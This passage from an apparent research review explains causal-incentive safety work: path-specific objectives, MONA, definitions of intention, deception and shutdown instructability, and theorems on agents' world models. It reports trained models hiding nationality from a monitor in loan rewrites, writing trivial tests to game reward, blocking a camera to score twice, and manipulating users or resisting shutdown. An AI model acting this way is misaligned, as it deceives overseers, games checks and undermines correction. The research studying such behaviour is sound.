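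In an invented example, a calm post earns the recommender 6 points directly and 0 by affecting the user's mood, while a provocative post earns 4 directly and 5 by affecting mood. Ordinary training favours the provocative post, by 9 to 6. A path-specific objective doesn't count the points earned through mood, so it favours the calm post, by 6 to 4.

An impact penalty, which lowers the system's score for any change in the user's preferences, might also lead it to choose the calm post, but it would discourage other changes too. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a post about astronomy earns 7 directly and happens to give the user a new interest that doesn't otherwise affect the reward. A system with the path-specific objective would show it. An impact penalty of 5 would cut the post's score to 2, so the system would show the calm post instead. The penalty also gives the system a reason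 to keep the user from developing new interests at all. Ward and colleagues write that "impact measures try not to influence, while path-specific objectives don't try to influence".

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. An agent whose objective treats the person as still on the path takes the long way. If this agent pushes the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short way, because it can respond to where the person is even though it has no reason to move them.

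In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommendations caused more because they kept showing people the same topics. Echo chambers can therefore form even when the recommender has no incentive to create them. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Designers also need a causal model of the user, which they rarely have.

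### Ignoring the future

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its total reward over many steps, so an early action can set up a later reward hack. Under myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if their steps look good to the overseer in advance.

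The team used causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive on anything after the current step, whereas an ordinary agent can have one on every later state and reward. MONA removes the incentive because no path runs from later states to the quantity the agent is optimising.

In one of three experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text alone. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with suspicion. When the researchers changed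 only the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect its performance.

The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide its reasoning, although the result looks like evidence that monitoring teaches systems to do so. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it.

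In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests. A model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote better programs, as measured by tests the model never saw. In a simple grid world, an ordinary agent blocked a camera with one box so that it could score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

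Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of each action, and it can still cheat in a single step, for example by writing a program that lists the expected answers. Basing approval on real outcomes makes multi-step hacks possible again. In the loan task, the team had a frozen copy of the model make the final decision and used the result as the approval score, and the model learned to pass nationality to the copy. MONA also rules out brilliant plans that no overseer would recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for 2025 systems because they thought the risks from those systems were still limited.

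### Intention and manipulation

Researchers need a definition of trying before they can say that a system doesn't "try" to influence someone. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) provides one. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

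With the invented numbers above, the ordinary recommender intends to change the user's mood, because if the calm post also brought the 5 points from mood, it would earn 11 points and beat the provocative post's 9. When an agent has several reasons, none sufficient alone, the formal definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that passes this test. The graphical test for intention is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive.

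The 2024 paper also describes a behavioural version, in which the experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. GPT-4 told a user who feared a heart attack to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin, so by this test it had intended to get an ambulance to the user. But the test can go wrong, because adding words to a prompt rarely changes just one variable. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, then refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." By the same test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about.

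The fifth post defines manipulation as "intentional and covert influence". A reader objected in the comments that "covert" is subjective, because anything can appeal to the biases of the wrong person. One of the authors replied that designers train recommenders neither to use covert means nor to avoid them, and that covert means may be the easiest way to get reward. The reader proposed defining manipulation as influence that gets past a person's boundary, much as something might stab through a bacterium's membrane instead of entering through its channels. The author answered that by "covert" he roughly meant bypassing rational deliberation, and that such a boundary is hard to define because covert messages arrive through the same eyes and ears as honest ones.

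Neither of them produced a test for covertness. Path-specific objectives don't need one, because this definition of manipulation requires intention, which they remove. But they also remove any incentive to influence the user openly, including by teaching or honest persuasion.

### Deception

This cost shows up in early experiments on deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Ward, Everitt and colleagues introduced in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it is false. One agent deceives another about a statement if three conditions hold:

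1. The deceiver intentionally causes the other agent's decision.
2. The other agent believes the statement, and it is false.
3. The deceiver does not believe it.

In their first game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak defender, but sees only whether the defender defends or retreats. The defender's best policy is always to defend, which gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points on average, compared with 2.8 for an honest defender. The opponent then attacks only if it sees a retreat, so a weak defender deceives the opponent by defending. A path-specific objective that ignores the opponent's reaction makes the defender honest, because the defender is then rewarded only for doing what suits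 its type.

In the second game, one agent sees a number and sends a signal to another agent, which bets on what the number is. The sender usually benefits from a correct bet, but 10% of the time it would gain more from a particular wrong one. Since the sender can earn points only by influencing the bet, the path-specific objective left it with nothing to learn. Sahbane and colleagues got honest signalling by *shielding*, which checks each improved policy and rejects it if it is found to be deceptive. They could check every possible situation only because the games were tiny, and they had to supply an honest policy to start from.

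The survey *AI Deception* (2025) treats deception as an observed behaviour of language models and AI agents. Following research on animal signalling, it defines deception as causing false beliefs to secure an outcome that benefits the deceiver.

### Accepting shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, consider a chatbot that aims to keep its user talking. It can influence whether the user asks it to stop, and can then ignore the request. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown, S = 0 that the system and any agents it has created shut down, and U the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

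- *Obedience*: the system always shuts down if the human requests it, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- *Vigilance*: the system makes sure that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be better off without it.
- *Caution*: shutting the system down would not leave the human worse off than neutral, so E[U] ≥ 0 under do(S = 0). This stops a system from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable.

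They prove that any such system has E[U] ≥ 0. Whenever letting it continue would be worse than stopping it, the human asks it to stop and it does. The system is therefore at least as good for the human, on average, as shutdown, and caution guarantees that shutdown is no worse than neutral.

A system could also shut down at the right times without following instructions. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that works out what its user really wants, manipulates the user, and then does the opposite of what the user asks. This goes well until the user's values change and they simply want it to obey. Carey and Everitt prove that a system avoids obstructing a human whose values change exactly when the system is obedient and the human is vigilant, provided that the change doesn't make the human less vigilant.

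Their definition still permits some manipulation. A shutdown instructable system could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as they were better off overall. In other respects, the definition is stricter than the one in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), which allows a system to resist shutdown for a while if it shuts down eventually.

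Getting a system to meet the three conditions is difficult. One existing method, causal indifference, uses a path-specific objective that ignores the system's influence on the human's request. The system then has no reason to prevent the request and prepares to obey it, but it also has no reason to keep the human well informed. Carey and Everitt instead propose that the system maximise its task reward subject to all three conditions. This works whenever some policy satisfies them, but designers would need to know the human's true utility function, which appears in the definitions of both vigilance and caution. If they knew that function, they could train the system to maximise it directly.

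Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human or rewarding the system for keeping its effects small and reversible. Obedience doesn't depend on the human's utility function, but it requires the system to understand what shutdown involves, which is complicated if the system runs a power grid or has handed work to other systems. Obedience is also a causal concept, and they suspect a system will need a causal model to remain obedient in unfamiliar conditions.

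## Generalisation: the missing post and the theorems that followed

Ward and colleagues ended the fifth post by promising another on misgeneralisation, in which a system extends feedback, even correct feedback, in ways nobody intended. They said it would also cover how to infer the causal model a system uses, by combining experiments on its behaviour with research on its internal workings. When a reader asked where to find the post, an author replied that it had got "stuck on the backburner" and that most of its content would come from a research paper.

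Richens and Everitt (2024) address a different problem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, namely what an agent must know if it does perform well in new conditions. They measure performance by a utility function that the observer already knows. An agent that had learned the wrong goal would do badly by this measure, so their theorems would not apply to it. The paper therefore does not explain why a system might pursue the wrong goal.

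### What robust agents must know

Richens and Everitt treat a distributional shift as an intervention on the environment. The intervention might fix a variable at one value, move every object in an image by the same distance, or be picked at random from several such changes. The agent learns which shift has occurred and must choose a policy without further practice. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best possible.

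Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so good decisions require knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under every shift of this type, an observer can work out from the agent's policies the exact causal graph and probabilities for all the variables that influence its utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the observer gets an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret, and may miss some weak influences. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy under any of these shifts, and an approximate one is enough for low regret.

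The theorems hold for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require finely tuned parameters, for example so that a variable changes how much the outcome varies but never its average, and so never affects the best decision.

### Finding where the decision flips

To see how the proof works, suppose that a neighbour bets on whether Mr Jones's lawn will be green tomorrow, scoring 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. As in the first lawn example, the sprinkler is on 30% of the time, and the grass is always green when watered and green 30% of the time when not. The observer knows the scoring rule and sees the bets, but doesn't know the percentages or the direction of the arrow.

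The observer first wants to know how often the grass is green when someone holds the sprinkler off. The neighbour would bet against green in that case, but would bet on green if someone painted the grass green. So the observer announces a lottery in which someone will hold the sprinkler off with probability q and will otherwise paint the grass green. The chance of green grass is then 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q, and the neighbour's bet flips when this equals one half, at q of about 0.71. The observer doesn't know the 0.3 but sees where the bet flips. If p is the unknown chance of green grass with the sprinkler off, the observer can solve 1 − (1 − p)q = 0.5 at that q to get p = 0.3.

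A similar lottery with brown paint shows that the grass is always green when someone holds the sprinkler on. Since changing the sprinkler changes the grass, the arrow runs from the sprinkler to the grass. The observer then leaves the sprinkler alone and uses another lottery to find the overall chance of green grass, 0.51. If s is the probability that the sprinkler is on, then s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.51, so s = 0.3. The observer now has the whole model, although the neighbour never bet on the sprinkler.

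A neighbour who had only watched the lawn might believe the model with the arrow reversed, and think the grass would stay green 51% of the time with the sprinkler held off. They would bet on green and win 30% of the time, while betting against green would win 70%. The wrong arrow loses them 0.4 points per bet, so a neighbour with low regret can't be relying on it.

If the neighbour's expected score can fall up to 0.05 short of the best possible, the bet may flip anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, and the observer's estimate of p will be between 0.26 and 0.33. This assumes that the bet flips only once, although the limit on regret would also allow the neighbour to switch back and forth within that range.

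Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They used the agents' decisions to reconstruct the graph and the probabilities, and compared the errors with those of random guessing at different levels of regret.

The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Labelled examples from a single source generally aren't enough to determine which way an arrow runs, so no training method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts from such data alone, unless it makes further assumptions about the environment.

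### Having the information and using it

Richens and Everitt conclude that a robust agent "must have learned a causal model", but they prove only that the agent's policy contains the same information as one. If a neighbour had memorised a table of the right bet for every lottery, an observer could recover the causal model from the table, even though the neighbour might never think about what sprinklers do to grass. The observer also chooses the variables before asking any questions, so Worley's worry that an AI system may divide up the world differently from its owner remains.

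Experiments on a particular system's internals can test whether it stores and uses a model. Richens and Everitt cite a GPT that learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, its predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training data.

The theorem's conditions are also demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe, and with every random mixture of those changes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned part of the model.

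A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect anything else that matters to its utility. Bets and most classification tasks meet this condition, but Mr Jones's sprinkler and a recommender that can change its users' preferences don't. The restriction excludes every case where an agent could have an instrumental control incentive, so the 2024 theorem doesn't cover the systems that the rest of the sequence is mainly about.

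Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) says that Ceriscioli and Mohan did so in 2025 for agents that make a series of decisions and influence their environment along the way.

Yamin and colleagues study agents that are not told about the shift. Richens and Everitt had argued that telling an agent can only make the task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs all the knowledge it would need if it were told. But it also needs a memory. For example, suppose a robot works in two houses with identical hallways, where the kitchen is on the left in one and on the right in the other. To do well in both, it must have some memory of which house it is in when it reaches the hallway. Yamin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also show that such a memory need not contain a model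 of how the environment works, unless the memory is rich enough to predict how well each action would serve a range of further goals.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) approaches the same problem by designing an agent that has an explicit causal model and tracks both the state of the world and which shift has probably occurred.

### New goals in a familiar environment

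Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. For them, a world model is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. If the agent's failure rate is δ, its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then recover every P with an error of at most

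√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11. Halving it requires goals with up to 201 subgoals. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.02 at n = 51, so the agent might not distinguish that event from an impossible one.

The proof again works by finding where the agent's choice flips. Suppose a robot opens a sticky door on 70% of its pushes. It must press a red or blue button, then push the closed door ten times. If it pressed red, its goal is for the door to open at most r times, and if it pressed blue, more than r times. At r = 6 the blue button is better, with a 65% chance of success. At r = 7 the red one is better, with a 62% chance. An observer who sees the robot switch from blue to red between these values can infer that the median number of openings is 7, so a push works roughly 70% of the time. More pushes would give a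 finer estimate.

Agents with one-step goals don't need this knowledge. To open the door with a single action, the robot only has to know that pushing is more likely to work than pulling. It would push whether the chances were 70% and 40% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal only for one-step goals reveals nothing definite about any of the probabilities.

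They tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents that trained on longer records of random behaviour could handle longer goals, and the error in the recovered model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of the agents, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

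Adapting to new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. Suppose Mr Jones knows, for each of his actions, the probability of every combination of sprinkler and grass states at the next moment. He can plan for any goal involving the two without knowing which influences the other at that moment. He would need to know this only if someone intervened, for example by painting the grass. The 2025 theorem therefore supports the claim that general agents must be able to predict the effects of their own actions, but it doesn't show that they must know the causal structure of everything around them.

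The 2025 paper also comes closer to the subject of the unwritten post. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer can use the same method on an agent that acts well according to its own, possibly mistaken, model of the world. The method then recovers the agent's model instead of the true one. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, and the observer must still know the agent's goal.

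### How much competence is enough?

Several papers from 2026 change the conditions of the 2025 theorem. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent with a higher rate could choose its button by tossing a coin, and the observer would learn nothing from its choice. For agents that don't act at random, he also shows that simpler goals, with just two alternative sequences, are enough.

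Cifuentes's proof shows that the goals are strange. Once the robot has pressed a button, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it has no deadline and will eventually push the door often enough. It only needs to pick the right button. It could even succeed blindfolded, without ever knowing that it had. Cifuentes suggests that his result for agents with limited sight might fail if slow agents were penalised.

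Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, also find the class of goals unnatural and consider an agent that maximises a single reward instead. An observer who knows nothing about an environment with N states and M actions gains exactly N log₂ M bits of information by learning which policy is optimal, because each of the M^N possible policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments.

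The environment in the 2025 experiment had 20 states and five actions. Specifying a policy that assigns one action to each state takes about 46 bits, while a full world model would have to specify 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent can therefore be perfect at one task while its policy contains only a small part of a world model. The 2025 theorem depends on the agent being good at many different tasks.

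The agent need not be good at every test goal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that low average regret over the test goals is enough to recover an approximate model. This fits what Richens and colleagues saw in their experiment. His result also covers agents that act partly at random.

### Are causal safety methods practical?

Many of the group's proposed safety methods require a causal model of the people or systems an AI will affect. Critics doubt that these methods are practical because such models are hard to learn. Richens and Everitt reply that any sufficiently capable agent must already have learned one, and that designers can extract it. Richens and colleagues add that the extracted model becomes more accurate as agents get better at long tasks, and they expect problems such as reward hacking to become important at that same stage.

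This reply has a timing problem. Designers need a causal model of the user before training so that they can write a path-specific objective, but they can extract a model only from an agent that is already capable. They could train an ordinary agent first and use its model to train a safer one, but they would then have built the system they were worried about.

The extracted model may also be the wrong type. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of what each action would do isn't, in general, enough to determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The group's accounts of harm and intention depend on such counterfactuals, so designers would have to add assumptions.

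Scale is another obstacle. One demonstration used two hidden variables and the other used 20 states, and in both the observer knew in advance which variables mattered. Nobody has a comparable list of variables for a person's political beliefs. Richens and colleagues leave it to future research to find methods that work at larger scales.

### Reception

The 2024 paper received an honourable mention in the outstanding paper awards at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. By 2026, researchers outside the group were extending both theorems. Cifuentes and Harwood and colleagues work at Dovetail Research, with funding from the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British government research agency. Nayebi and most of Yamin's team are at Carnegie Mellon University.

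Much of this work builds on the group's results without using its causal diagrams. Cifuentes and Harwood and colleagues, for instance, describe environments by the probabilities of moving between states, as is standard in reinforcement learning. Hammond, a co-author of the first post, was still using causal models in 2026, in the research on when several agents amount to a single agent.
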